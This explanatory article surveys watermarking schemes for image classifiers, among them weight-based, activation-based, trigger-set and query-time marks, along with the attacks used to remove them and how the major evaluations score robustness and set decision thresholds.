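# How robust are watermarks in image classifiers? Attacks on them and how they are tested

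## What a classifier watermark is and what it must survive

A watermark in an image classifier is a hidden property that the owner adds to the network to recognise copies of it later. It is meant to help the owner show where a suspicious network came from, but it does not prevent copying. The idea comes from digital media, where publishers have long hidden marks in pictures, sound and film. A classifier's watermark is in the network itself, not in the ordinary pictures it sorts.

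A company might train a network to name the object in a photograph and sell access to it online. Training is expensive. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* that ResNet-50, a common design, takes up to several weeks to train on a machine with a Tesla M40 graphics processor. If an insider leaks the network file or an intruder steals it from the server, a rival could use it to sell a very similar service. The company cannot inspect the rival's machines, but like any customer it can send in pictures and read the labels that come back. Before release, it could have trained its network to give a hundred abstract images arbitrary labels that nobody could guess. If the rival's service returns the same labels for those images, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

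Evidence of this sort has mattered in real disputes, including two in which the models were not classifiers and nobody had planted a watermark. In 2024 OpenBMB, which publishes the MiniCPM models, investigated a rival model named Llama3-V and found that it could read ancient Chinese characters, an unannounced ability that OpenBMB had trained into its own model using in-house data. The two models even made identical mistakes on the characters, according to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024). National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) describes a ruling in favour of Douyin over a model that turns photographs into cartoons. The court compared the internals of Douyin's model with those of the defendant's and found them highly identical. A watermark provides such evidence by design, so the owner doesn't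 have to rely on finding an accidental quirk.

### The classifier and its spare room

An image classifier is a function that turns the pixel values of a picture into one number for each class it can name. It does so in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The results, the activations, feed the next layer. The last layer yields a raw score zᵢ for each class i, and the softmax formula converts these scores into class probabilities:

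pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and ship, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat".

Training starts with random weights and many labelled pictures. A loss function measures how wrong the network is. The usual one is cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many batches of pictures. Test accuracy is the share of unseen pictures that the trained network labels correctly.

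A large network can carry a watermark because it has more weights than its task needs. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) explains that many settings of the weights give about the same test accuracy, so the owner can steer training towards one that also carries extra information. Because editing the weights by hand would affect accuracy in ways that are hard to predict, the owner usually adds a term to the loss or extra images to the training set. Gradient descent then optimizes the weights for the task and the watermark together.

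The attacker has the same freedom. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, point out that a little further training changes the weights and leaves the network as good as before. This rules out the simple solution of registering a cryptographic hash of the weight file, because a hash identifies only an exact copy and a thief can evade it by changing a single digit.

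### Embedding, extracting and verifying

*SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes the eleven schemes it compares in terms of common steps. Embedding takes a network, a message (a bit string) and a watermark key, and returns a network that carries the message, called the source model. Extraction takes the key and any network, and returns a bit string. Verification compares the extracted string with the original message. The watermark accuracy is the share of positions at which the two agree, so 93 matches out of 100 bits give 0.93. The network counts as marked if its watermark accuracy reaches the decision threshold, which the owner sets in advance.

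In *DeepTracer* (2025), a cut-off of 20 per cent success on the secret images was enough to separate marked from unmarked networks, so a copy could lose three quarters of the secret responses and still be detected. A message of random bits needs a cut-off above one half, because an unrelated network matches about half the bits by chance.

The watermark key is the secret the owner needs to read the mark. In many schemes it is a trigger set, which consists of images with secretly chosen labels that the owner has trained the source model to return. In others it is a matrix that the owner multiplies by a layer's weights to recover the mark's bits. With a fingerprint, by contrast, the owner leaves the network unchanged and looks for input images on which it already behaves unusually.

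Some marks can only be detected, while others also carry a message. A reader that detects a mark and extracts N bits from it has 2ᴺ + 1 possible outputs, one of them being "no mark". When N = 0, the only outputs are "present" and "absent", so a mark without a message is called a zero-bit mark. (Lukas and colleagues still write such a mark as a string of ones, one for each trigger image that the network labels as planned, so that the same accuracy measure covers both kinds.) Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, notes that an owner who distributes several copies can put a different serial number in each and so learn which recipient leaked one. A message can also hold the owner's digital signature, which ties the mark to a person or firm.

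### Who can see what

White-box access to a classifier means access to its weights, while black-box access means only being able to submit images and see the outputs. The owner checking for a watermark and the attacker copying the classifier may have different kinds of access.

To check a mark in the weights or inner-layer activations, the owner needs white-box access to the suspect network. Lee and colleagues doubt that a thief would ever grant it short of litigation, so they study only trigger sets, which the owner can check with queries alone. The owner's choice of check also depends on whether the service returns the full list of class probabilities or only the top label. The check in *DeepTracer* needs only labels. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) read their marks from complete scores or inner features, and leave services that return only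 labels out of scope.

An attacker with white-box access has the model file itself, through a break-in, an insider, or a licence whose terms the attacker then ignores. The mark in that file is still intact, so the attacker has to remove it. An attacker with black-box access turns to model extraction, which means collecting pictures, having the source model label them, and training a new network on those labels. The new network shares no trained weights with the source model, and the attacker may never have sent in a trigger image. Any mark the new network inherits must, as Karim and colleagues put it, travel through the outputs it imitates. A black-box attacker may therefore lose the mark without trying. White-box access is still the stronger position, because its holder can also carry out every black-box attack.

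A surrogate model is the network an attacker obtains by either route. An unmarked model is one trained independently of the source model.

Attackers also differ in what they know. The watermark key stays secret, but some attackers may know the general method. Lee and colleagues argue that an insider can always leak the algorithm, and that a watermark whose security depends on keeping the algorithm secret is of little use. An adaptive attack exploits knowledge of the scheme but not of the key.

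### Requirements, and why robustness alone is empty

Surveys of the field give slightly different lists of what a good mark needs. The common core is this:

| Requirement | Usual name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Little accuracy loss | Fidelity | The source model classifies ordinary images about as well as an unmarked model |
| Robustness | Robustness | Surrogate models still carry the mark |
| No false accusations | Integrity | Unmarked models fail the ownership test |
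| Capacity | Capacity | The mark can hold a long message |
| Efficiency | Efficiency | Embedding and checking cost little compared with training |
| Secrecy | Undetectability | Nobody can readily find the mark without the key |

Accuracy and efficiency are the easier requirements to meet. Lukas and colleagues found that embedding a watermark lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, both on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training pictures in a thousand classes. One scheme lost more than three points on ImageNet. Embedding took at most about a fifth of the original training time on CIFAR-10, and far less on ImageNet. Capacity is harder to combine with robustness. Li and colleagues explain that the simplest way to make a bit survive is to spread it over many weights or add error-correcting bits, both of which leave less room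 for the message. Secrecy matters mostly as a first line of defence, since a thief who knows that a mark exists can withhold the copy or try to remove the mark.

A watermarking scheme must be judged on both its robustness and its integrity, where integrity means that it does not accuse innocent parties. Lukas and colleagues define robustness by comparing the message extracted from the source model with the one extracted from the surrogate model. For any removal attack, the two must agree in a share of at least 1 − ε of their bits, where ε is a small tolerance. An extractor that ignores the network and always outputs a string of ones, meaning "marked", meets this condition with ε = 0 against every attack, but it would also accuse every honest competitor. An extractor that always outputs "unmarked" never accuses an innocent party, but it also never catches a thief.

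Their formula for integrity sets an upper limit, again written ε, on the agreement between the messages from a marked and an unmarked model. For random bits, that limit cannot be near zero, because about half the bits will agree by chance.

Adi and colleagues don't count two ways of getting an unmarked network as successful attacks. The attacker could damage the network so badly that nobody would pay for its answers, or could legitimately train a new one from scratch, given enough data and computing power. A removal attack therefore counts only if the surrogate model keeps good test accuracy and the attacker lacked the data or computing power to do without the source model. Lukas and colleagues allow the attacker correct labels for at most a third of the data. They don't limit computing time, but they record how long each attack takes compared with training from scratch.

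Experiments also cannot show that a watermark survives "any removal attack", as the definition requires. Lee and colleagues note that researchers could in principle prove a lower bound on robustness, but that trigger-set schemes were instead tested against selected attacks. Such tests yield an upper bound, because one successful attack breaks the scheme but any number of failed attacks doesn't show that the next will fail too.

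### The security game

Lukas and colleagues combine robustness and integrity in a game between the owner and the attacker, like the games cryptographers use to define security.

1. Two networks, M and M₀, go through training and reach good accuracy. The owner receives M.
2. The owner embeds a secret message in M with a secret key, which produces the source model.
3. The attacker takes the source model and derives a surrogate model, M₁, from it.
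4. A fair coin decides whether the owner receives M₀ or M₁. The owner does not see the coin.
5. The owner runs the verification. The attacker wins if the verdict is correct with a probability of at most ½ + ε.

Suppose the test flags 95 per cent of surrogate models and 5 per cent of unmarked ones. The owner is then right 95 per cent of the time, and the attacker loses. If a better attack cuts the detection rate to 5 per cent, the test flags surrogate and unmarked models equally often, and the owner is right half the time: ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.5. The extractor that always outputs "marked" also scores one half, so in that case the attacker wins without doing anything to the source model.

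The game treats missing a thief and wrongly accusing a competitor as equally serious errors, though few courts would. It is also hard for the attacker to win. If an attack let half of all stolen copies go undetected, the owner in this example would still be right 72.5 per cent of the time, and the attacker would lose. A thief with only one copy to hide might accept a 50 per cent chance of going undetected.

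### The routes of attack

The most direct attack is to alter the stolen network. The attacker can train it further on ordinary pictures (fine-tuning), set some of its weights to zero (pruning) or store them with less precision, hoping that the watermark fades before the test accuracy does. A more targeted attack reconstructs the secret trigger images, then trains the network to stop responding to them. If the watermark is in the weights, the attacker can make other changes, such as shifting or reordering the numbers from which the owner reads the message.

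In model extraction, an attacker copies a classifier's behaviour without using its weights. Whether the watermark transfers to the copy depends on how closely it is tied to the answers the attacker collects.

An attacker can also leave the watermark in place and interfere with the ownership test. Trigger images often look unlike anything a normal customer would send, so the attacker's service can return random labels for suspicious images. It can also blur or compress every image before classifying it, which may damage a delicate trigger pattern.

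The remaining attack is to fake ownership. A thief can embed a second mark in the stolen network, or search for images that happen to work as a trigger set, and then claim to be the rightful owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes what it calls a false claim, in which a dishonest accuser prepares evidence that will pass the test against a network that somebody else trained independently. The security game does not cover this attack, because the owner in the game embeds a genuine mark and has no reason to cheat.

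## How the main schemes embed a mark

Lukas and colleagues sort their eleven schemes into four families, according to what carries the mark and when the owner adds it. The owner can write the mark into the weights or activations, train the network on trigger images chosen independently of it, compute trigger images from the trained network, or leave the network unchanged and put the mark in the answers it gives customers. All eleven schemes were claimed to be robust, but none withstood every attack that Lukas and colleagues tried. For seven schemes, the papers do not specify whether robustness includes model extraction. Adi and colleagues assume the attacker has limited computing time, and Lukas and colleagues read the other three as claiming to resist any removal attack.

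### Marks in weights and activations

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed to be the first watermark for a neural network. It sits in one convolutional layer, which holds a stack of filters. These small blocks of weights slide across the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges. A thief can shuffle the filters without changing the network's output if they reorder the next layer's weights to match. The owner therefore averages the weights at each position across all the filters, which gives the same list of means whatever order the filters are in.

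The watermark key is a matrix X of random numbers, with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each mean weight wᵢ by the corresponding number in row j, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

bⱼ = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise bⱼ = 0

If a layer has only two mean weights, 0.2 and −0.1, and the key has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 2), the first row gives 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the first bit is 1. The second row gives −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so the second bit is 0.

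On a network without a mark, about half the bits come out wrong (53 per cent in one test by Uchida and colleagues). To make the right bits appear, the owner adds an embedding loss E_R to the ordinary loss E₀ during training:

E = E₀ + λ E_R

E_R = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ))

Here yⱼ is the sum for bit j mapped into the range from 0 to 1, and E_R is the cross-entropy between these values and the message. The factor λ, which Uchida and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how strongly the message influences the weights. The matrix stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the message. Suppose the owner of the two-weight layer wants to embed the message 1, 1. Two steps of size 0.1 on the embedding loss alone move the mean weights to about (0.18, 0.21). The sums are then 0.39 and 0.25, so both bits are read as 1.

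With a random matrix, every bit depends on all the mean weights at once. Li and colleagues explain that the bits don't interfere with one another because long rows of random numbers are nearly at right angles. Uchida and colleagues also tried storing each bit in a single weight, or in the difference between two weights. Both methods visibly distorted the distribution of the weights, which could reveal the mark, and they raised the test error on CIFAR-10 from 8.04 per cent to 8.21 and 8.37. With the random matrix it was 7.97. The message has to be shorter than the list of mean weights, which had 576 entries in the smallest layer they marked. The mark also has to be embedded during training. When Uchida and colleagues adjusted the weights of a finished network without regard to its task, the test error had risen to 10.57 per cent by the time all 256 bits were right.

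Uchida and colleagues found that a 256-bit message survived further training on ordinary pictures with no wrong bits. It also survived when they set the smallest 65 per cent of the marked layer's weights to zero, and at 80 per cent only two bits were wrong. They did not claim that it resists overwriting, in which a thief embeds a second message by the same method. In a preliminary test, overwriting flipped 30.9 per cent of the original bits in the layer with the fewest mean weights and 0.4 per cent in the layer with the most. They left the problem for future work.

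*DeepMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) adapted the method to trace leaks by giving each recipient's copy a different binary code. The owner assigns each bit a vector perpendicular to all the others, then adds the vectors for 1s and subtracts those for 0s to get a target vector. The embedding loss is the mean squared difference between this target and the product of the secret matrix and the mean weights. To read the code, the owner recomputes the product and correlates it with each perpendicular vector, counting a correlation above 0.85 as a 1.

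The codes protect against recipients who average their copies to blur the mark. Averaging leaves the correlation at +1 or −1 where two colluders' codes agree and cancels it to 0 where they differ, so a 1 survives only where every colluder had a 1. If the codes of two recipients are 1100110 and 1110001, the average gives 1100000. The owner picks the codes so that every small group leaves a different pattern. With 31 recipients, Chen and colleagues identified all members of groups of up to five and accused nobody falsely, even after fine-tuning or pruning. In larger groups the detection rate fell, eventually to 19 per cent. Chen and colleagues call the codes fingerprints, but Lukas and colleagues count DeepMarks as a watermark because the owner changes the weights to embed the codes.

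In a third scheme, *DeepSigns*, the same research group (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) put the message in the activations. When a network processes many pictures of one class, the activations in a given layer form a cluster around some average. *DeepSigns* shifts these averages for one or more chosen classes. One extra loss term tightens the clusters and pushes them apart. Another works like Uchida's embedding loss, with a cluster's average in place of the mean weights. The key is the secret matrix and some training pictures from the chosen classes, 1 per cent of the training data in their experiments. The owner runs these pictures through the suspect network, averages the activations, multiplies by the matrix and reads off the bits.

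Darvish Rouhani and colleagues reported no wrong bits after fine-tuning, and the mark survived the removal of 90 to 99 per cent of the weights, depending on the network. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because in one of the three fine-tuning tests the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 81 to 60 per cent, which made the stolen network much less useful. The messages were also short, at four bits per class in the two smaller networks and 128 in the largest. *DeepSigns* includes a separate trigger-set version for owners with only black-box access, which survived less pruning (35 to 60 per cent). Lukas and colleagues tested the white-box version.

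### Backdoors as trigger sets

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone deliberately trains into a network. Security researchers first studied backdoors as an attack, in which a dishonest supplier delivers a network that works well except on images with a secret pattern, where it gives the answer the supplier wants. Adi and colleagues define a backdoor as a set of images T together with a wrong label for each. A network contains the backdoor if it mislabels at most a small share ε of ordinary images and departs from the planted labels on at most a share ε of T. A classifier's owner can plant a backdoor in the same way, with T as the trigger set.

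Training needs no new loss term, because gradient descent processes the trigger images like any other examples. Lee and colleagues point out that these schemes differ in how the owner makes the images and picks the labels.

Adi and colleagues use abstract images unrelated to the network's task and assign each one a random label. The owner can include them from the start of training or fine-tune a trained network on them. The random labels make it easy to calculate the risk of a false accusation. With ten classes and 100 trigger images, an unmarked model will match about ten labels by chance, however it classifies the images. The probability of matching 30 or more is about one in 40 million.

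Three more schemes come from Zhang and colleagues, and Lukas and colleagues describe how each makes its trigger images:

- Content: pictures from one ordinary class, all with the same secret overlay, such as a white square that covers part of the image.
- Noise: the same idea, but the overlay is a fixed pattern of random noise.
- Unrelated: pictures from another domain, such as cars for a network that sorts animals.

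All three assign the same randomly chosen class to the whole trigger set, so the calculation for Adi's scheme does not apply to them. If the trigger images are pictures of cars and the owner's label is "tortoise", an unmarked model that happens to classify most cars as tortoises will match most of the trigger set. The owner would have to test the images on unmarked models to rule this out.

Adi and colleagues used a formal argument and experiments to support their claim that the mark is hard to remove. They assume that any procedure that removes the backdoor and yields an accurate network would yield an equally accurate one, in the same time, from an arbitrary starting network. A thief who could remove the backdoor would therefore gain nothing by stealing the network. The argument shows that a backdoor with this property makes a good watermark, but only experiments can show whether real backdoors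 have it. According to Lee and colleagues, Adi and colleagues tested fine-tuning and the embedding of a second mark, but not pruning or model extraction. Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning, pruning and the forging of trigger images.

In Adi's scheme, the owner also publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of bits that fixes the trigger set and its labels without revealing them. Opening the commitment later reveals them and shows that the owner chose the trigger set before seeing the suspect model's outputs.

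### Trigger sets computed from the trained network

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. The simplest way to make one is the fast gradient sign method. It applies the gradient calculation from training to the pixels instead of the weights, and uses it to make the network do worse. For an image x and a loss J, the method computes

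x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

which makes every pixel lighter or darker by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Each change has little effect, but even a small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, and they all push the same way. With ε = 0.25, the method fooled a classifier of handwritten digits on 89 per cent of the test images in an experiment by Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*.

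Le Merrer and colleagues' scheme, Frontier Stitching, reshapes the boundaries between classes using images altered to confuse the network. The network mislabels half of the images in the trigger set and still labels the other half correctly, though all were altered in the same way. The owner fine-tunes the network until it labels all of them correctly. The boundary bends around the images the network had got wrong, while the others keep it from moving too far. They likened the result to stitching. Unlike a backdoor, the scheme teaches the network true answers, so a marked network stands out by correctly labelling images that should confuse other networks.

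The decision threshold is based on the assumption that an unmarked model gets each trigger image right with probability one half. If so, it will make fewer than 42 errors on 100 images less than 5 per cent of the time, so Le Merrer and colleagues declare a network marked if it makes fewer than 42, which means a watermark accuracy of at least 59 per cent. A one-in-twenty chance of error is a lax standard for an accusation of theft. The assumption can also be wrong. Some unmarked models passed the test with ε at 0.025 or 0.1, presumably because any good classifier can read a digit that has barely changed, though none passed with ε at 0.5. Adi and colleagues similarly worried that nobody knew when adversarial examples made for one network would also fool another.

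Le Merrer and colleagues tested Frontier Stitching against pruning, a second form of compression, and further training on 1,000 new adversarial examples, using three small digit classifiers. They concluded that the mark was robust in all but two cases. In one of those, setting half the weights of a recurrent network to zero removed the mark in every run and left test accuracy at 98.7 per cent. They also wrote that their method assumes a bit-for-bit copy, and they left marks that can resist model extraction to future work. Lukas and colleagues list Frontier Stitching among the schemes that claim robustness against any removal attack, a broader claim than Le Merrer and colleagues made.

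A trigger set of this kind can also carry a message. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) uses a clustering algorithm to split the classes into two groups, 0 and 1, putting classes with similar average raw scores together. Suppose cat and dog are in group 0, and ship and lorry in group 1. To store a 0, the owner alters a picture of a cat until the network classifies it as "ship", then fine-tunes the network to classify it as "cat" again. An extra loss term penalises answers from the wrong group. To read the message, the owner submits the trigger images in order and notes the group of each answer, so "dog" would also be read as 0.

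Chen and colleagues make ten times as many adversarial examples as they need, because some also behave as planned on unmarked models. They keep only those that the marked network gets right and that four unmarked versions of the network get wrong. The message has 20 to 50 bits. They reported no wrong bits after fine-tuning or overwriting, and said that a thief could not prune the message away without a large loss of accuracy.

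BlackMarks accepts a claim of ownership only if every bit of the message is correct, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a thief need only flip one bit to defeat it. Allowing even one wrong bit, however, would have produced false claims of ownership in their own tests. They read messages from six unmarked models for each of three image collections, and in every collection at least one of these models matched all but one bit of some message. On ImageNet, one model matched 49 of 50 bits.

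Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, set out to make a trigger set that carries over to a copy trained only on the source model's answers. To show why ordinary backdoors do not carry over, they use a tiny network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if their sum exceeds 1. They also plant a rule that makes it answer 1 whenever the second number is −1. A copy trained on the network's answers to ordinary inputs learned the sum rule well but answered 0 when the second number was −1, because no ordinary input had triggered the planted rule.

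Real networks show a similar split. Jia and colleagues trained a network with a hidden layer of 32 units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and planted a backdoor triggered by a white square in the corner. Ordinary digits and trigger images activated largely different units. To prevent this, they use entanglement, training the network to represent both kinds of image in the same way so that a thief cannot copy its behavior on one without copying its behavior on the other.

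To measure entanglement they use the soft nearest neighbour loss. It takes a batch of N images from two groups, here the trigger images and ordinary images of the class that the owner wants as the trigger label. In a given layer, let dᵢⱼ be the distance between the activations for images i and j. The loss is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/T) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/T) ]

where j runs over the other images in the same group as i, and k over all other images in the batch. The temperature T determines how much distant images count. The fraction is the share of image i's closeness to other images that comes from its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, the fraction is almost 1 and the loss almost 0. If two large groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the loss about 0.69. A high value therefore means strong entanglement, so Jia and colleagues maximise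 this loss by subtracting it from the cross-entropy:

L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

The sum runs over the layers, and κ sets the balance between the mark's robustness and the network's accuracy. Training alternates between several batches of ordinary images, for which κ is zero, and one batch that mixes trigger images with ordinary images of the target class.

The trigger images resemble those of the Content scheme. They are pictures from one class with a small added pattern, which the network learns to put in another class. The owner places the pattern where the soft nearest neighbour loss is most sensitive to it. A poor choice of pattern can spoil the test. For example, a horizontal bar near the top of a handwritten 1 makes it look like a 7, so if 7 is the target class, networks without the watermark will also answer 7. To check a suspect network, the owner submits trigger images and tests statistically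 whether the target class comes up more often than expected by chance.

Jia and colleagues claimed robustness against model extraction. In six experiments, one of them on spoken words, the extracted copies gave the planted label for 38 per cent of the trigger images on average, compared with 6 per cent for an ordinary backdoor. Both figures exclude the share that an unmarked model would get by chance. An owner could establish the theft with 95 per cent confidence in fewer than 100 queries. The watermark reduced test accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average. It survived extraction much better on simple pictures than on harder ones. The copies gave the planted label for 66 per cent of trigger images on MNIST but 19 per cent on CIFAR-10, where even the source model did so for only 26 per cent.

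### Marks placed at query time

The last family leaves the source model unchanged and puts the mark in the answers that the online service returns. In *DAWN* (2019), as Lukas and colleagues describe it, the service gives a random false label to a small share of the images that customers submit, and adds each of these images to the watermark key with its false label. An attacker who trains a surrogate model on the answers also trains it on the false labels, which embeds the mark if the surrogate memorises them. The owner can then submit the same images to the surrogate and check for the same false labels.

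The false answers must be consistent. If the service labelled a picture "ship" once and "cat" the next time, an attacker could expose the false labels by asking twice. The service therefore compares the activations each new image produces in one layer with those of earlier images, and repeats its previous answer when it finds a close enough match. The comparison must also recognise slightly altered copies of a picture, which makes it an obvious target for an adaptive attack.

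Unlike the others, this scheme keeps giving false labels to honest customers as well as to thieves. If it mislabelled 0.5 per cent of queries, a customer who submitted 50,000 pictures would get 250 wrong answers on top of the network's own mistakes. It also does not protect against a thief who takes the model file, since the file contains no mark. The claim that it withstands any removal attack can therefore apply only to attackers with black-box access.

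The table follows the classification by Lukas and colleagues. Adi's scheme and DAWN probably count as multi-bit because each trigger image has its own label, so the sequence of labels can encode a message. If all the trigger images share one label, they can only show whether the mark is present.

| Scheme | Family | Access needed to check the mark | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Weights | White-box | Multi-bit |
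| DeepMarks | Weights | White-box | Multi-bit |
| DeepSigns | Activations | White-box | Multi-bit |
| Adi and colleagues | Trigger set independent of the model | Black-box | Multi-bit |
| Content, Noise, Unrelated | Trigger set independent of the model | Black-box | Zero-bit |
| Frontier Stitching | Trigger set dependent on the model | Black-box | Zero-bit |
| BlackMarks | Trigger set dependent on the model | Black-box | Multi-bit |
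| Jia and colleagues | Trigger set dependent on the model | Black-box | Zero-bit |
| DAWN | Placed at query time | Black-box | Multi-bit |

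## How a removal attempt is scored

The success of a removal attack depends on the surrogate model's remaining watermark accuracy and on the accuracy loss, which here means the drop in test accuracy from the source model to the surrogate. The attacker wants both to be low.

Lukas and colleagues limit the accuracy loss to five percentage points, as do Lee and colleagues. The source models used by Lukas and colleagues label 94.20 per cent of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 75.48 per cent on ImageNet. A five-point loss would therefore nearly double the error rate on CIFAR-10, from 5.8 to 10.8 per cent, but raise it by only a fifth on ImageNet, from 24.5 to 29.5 per cent. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) accepts any surrogate that keeps at least 90 per cent of the source model's accuracy. Its CIFAR-10 network is 91.5 per cent accurate, so the surrogate can lose about nine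 points rather than five.

The limit on watermark accuracy is the decision threshold, which is harder to justify because it also determines how often the owner would accuse an honest competitor.

### The two large evaluations

Lukas and Lee, with their colleagues, each ran eleven schemes through a common set of attacks.

| | Lukas and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes | 11, from all four families | 11, all checked with trigger sets |
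| Image collections | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | MNIST, GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet |
| Attacker's data for altering the network | A third of the training set | Half of the test set, plus pictures from another collection |
| Attacker's data for model extraction | The whole training set without its labels | The same as for altering the network |
| Largest accuracy loss allowed | 5 points | 5 points |
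| Decision threshold | One per scheme and collection, measured on unmarked models | Several values from 10 to 80 per cent; 80 for the final verdicts |

Six schemes appear in both studies: Adi's, Content, Noise, Unrelated, Frontier Stitching and Jia's. *DeepSigns* also appears in both, but Lee and colleagues tested its trigger-set version. They call the other four schemes they tested Mark, Passport, Encoder and Exp. Unusually, Exp takes its trigger images from the same distribution as the ordinary training images. Lee and colleagues attacked 55 watermarked networks, one for each combination of the eleven schemes and five collections.

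The attackers in the two studies had very different amounts of data. In the study by Lukas and colleagues, an attacker who alters the network gets about 16,700 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, and the owner uses the rest to embed the mark. An attacker who extracts a copy gets all 50,000, with the source model's answers in place of the true labels. Lukas and colleagues made this exception because extraction needs a lot of data, but few real thieves would have the owner's entire picture collection. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the attacker has 5,000 pictures, none of which the source model trained on. The attacker also adds pictures from CIFAR-100 and uses the source model to label them.

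In both studies, the attacker knows the network's architecture. Lukas and colleagues also tell the attacker which watermarking scheme the owner chose, but not its settings. Lee and colleagues run fine-tuning, pruning and model extraction twice, once for an attacker who knows nothing about the watermark except that it exists, and once as adaptive attacks. Even the adaptive attacker doesn't have the images the owner used to make the trigger set.

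Most schemes and attacks have settings, such as a learning rate or the share of weights to prune, and a careless choice could make either look weaker than it is. Lukas and colleagues therefore try several settings for each and treat the choice as a game between the model's owner and an attacker. Each pairing of settings scores zero if the attack fails and the surrogate's test accuracy if it succeeds. The owner picks the setting that keeps the attacker's best score as low as possible. Suppose that against a strong watermark, light pruning fails and heavy pruning produces a watermark-free surrogate with 90 per cent accuracy. Against a weak watermark, both succeed, with accuracies of 93 per cent for light pruning and 91 per cent for heavy. The owner chooses the strong watermark because it limits the attacker to 90 per cent instead of 93, and the attacker responds with heavy pruning. A scheme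 counts as robust only if the owner has a setting against which every attack scores zero.

The game assumes that both sides know all the scores. A real thief has no watermark key, so they can't measure the remaining watermark accuracy and have to guess which settings are harsh enough. The assumption is reasonable in a security test, which should err towards overestimating the attacker, but it means the results apply to a thief who guesses the right settings.

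### Deriving a threshold from unmarked models

Lukas and colleagues found that many papers on watermarking gave no method for setting a decision threshold, so they measured one for each scheme:

1. Generate 100 random watermark keys, each with 100 bits or trigger images.
2. Read every key from every unmarked model. There were 30 of these for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, which makes 3,000 and 2,000 scores.
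3. Fit a normal curve to the scores.
4. Place the threshold where only 5 per cent of the curve lies above it (p = 0.05), which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

For Adi's scheme, anyone can check the result with pencil and paper. An unmarked CIFAR-10 model matches 10 of the 100 random labels on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The threshold should therefore be

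θ = (10 + 1.645 × 3) / 100 ≈ 0.149

Lukas and colleagues report a threshold of 0.1504. Because matches come in whole numbers, an owner needs 16 matches at this threshold but only 15 at 0.149. An unmarked model reaches at least 15 matches 7.3 per cent of the time and at least 16 matches 4.0 per cent of the time.

On ImageNet, the same method sets the threshold too low. An unmarked model matches 0.1 labels out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.316, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.0062, close to the reported 0.0066. One match out of 100 scores 0.01, so a single match counts as proof of theft. If an unmarked model matches each label by chance, with probability 1 in 1,000, it gets at least one match with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. This is nearly twice the intended rate, because the formula uses a normal curve, which is a poor fit for a count that is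 almost always 0 or 1. Requiring two matches would have cut the rate to about 0.5 per cent.

A threshold this low also makes the attacker's task harder. An attack on Adi's scheme on ImageNet counts as successful only if the surrogate model matches none of the 100 labels. Even an attack that removed the watermark completely, leaving only chance matches, would count as a failure about one time in ten.

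The table compares the thresholds that Lukas and colleagues measured with those the same formula gives if all 100 positions are independent draws. The chance of a match is assumed to be 1/10 or 1/1,000 for a class label, and 1/2 for a bit or a Frontier Stitching image.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10, measured | CIFAR-10, from chance | ImageNet, measured | ImageNet, from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 0.1504 | 0.149 | 0.0066 | 0.0062 |
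| DAWN | 0.1641 | 0.149 | 0.0061 | 0.0062 |
| Unrelated | 0.1485 | 0.149 | 0.0074 | 0.0062 |
| Content | 0.0717 | 0.149 | 0.0018 | 0.0062 |
| Noise | 0.4867 | 0.149 | 0.0229 | 0.0062 |
| Jia | 0.0518 | 0.149 | 0.1638 | 0.0062 |
| Frontier Stitching | 0.5330 | 0.582 | 0.7164 | 0.582 |
| BlackMarks | 0.6225 | 0.582 | 0.8073 | 0.582 |
| Uchida | 0.5798 | 0.582 | 0.5817 | 0.582 |
| DeepSigns | 0.5254 | 0.582 | 0.5848 | 0.582 |
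| DeepMarks | 0.3964 | – | 0.3183 | – |

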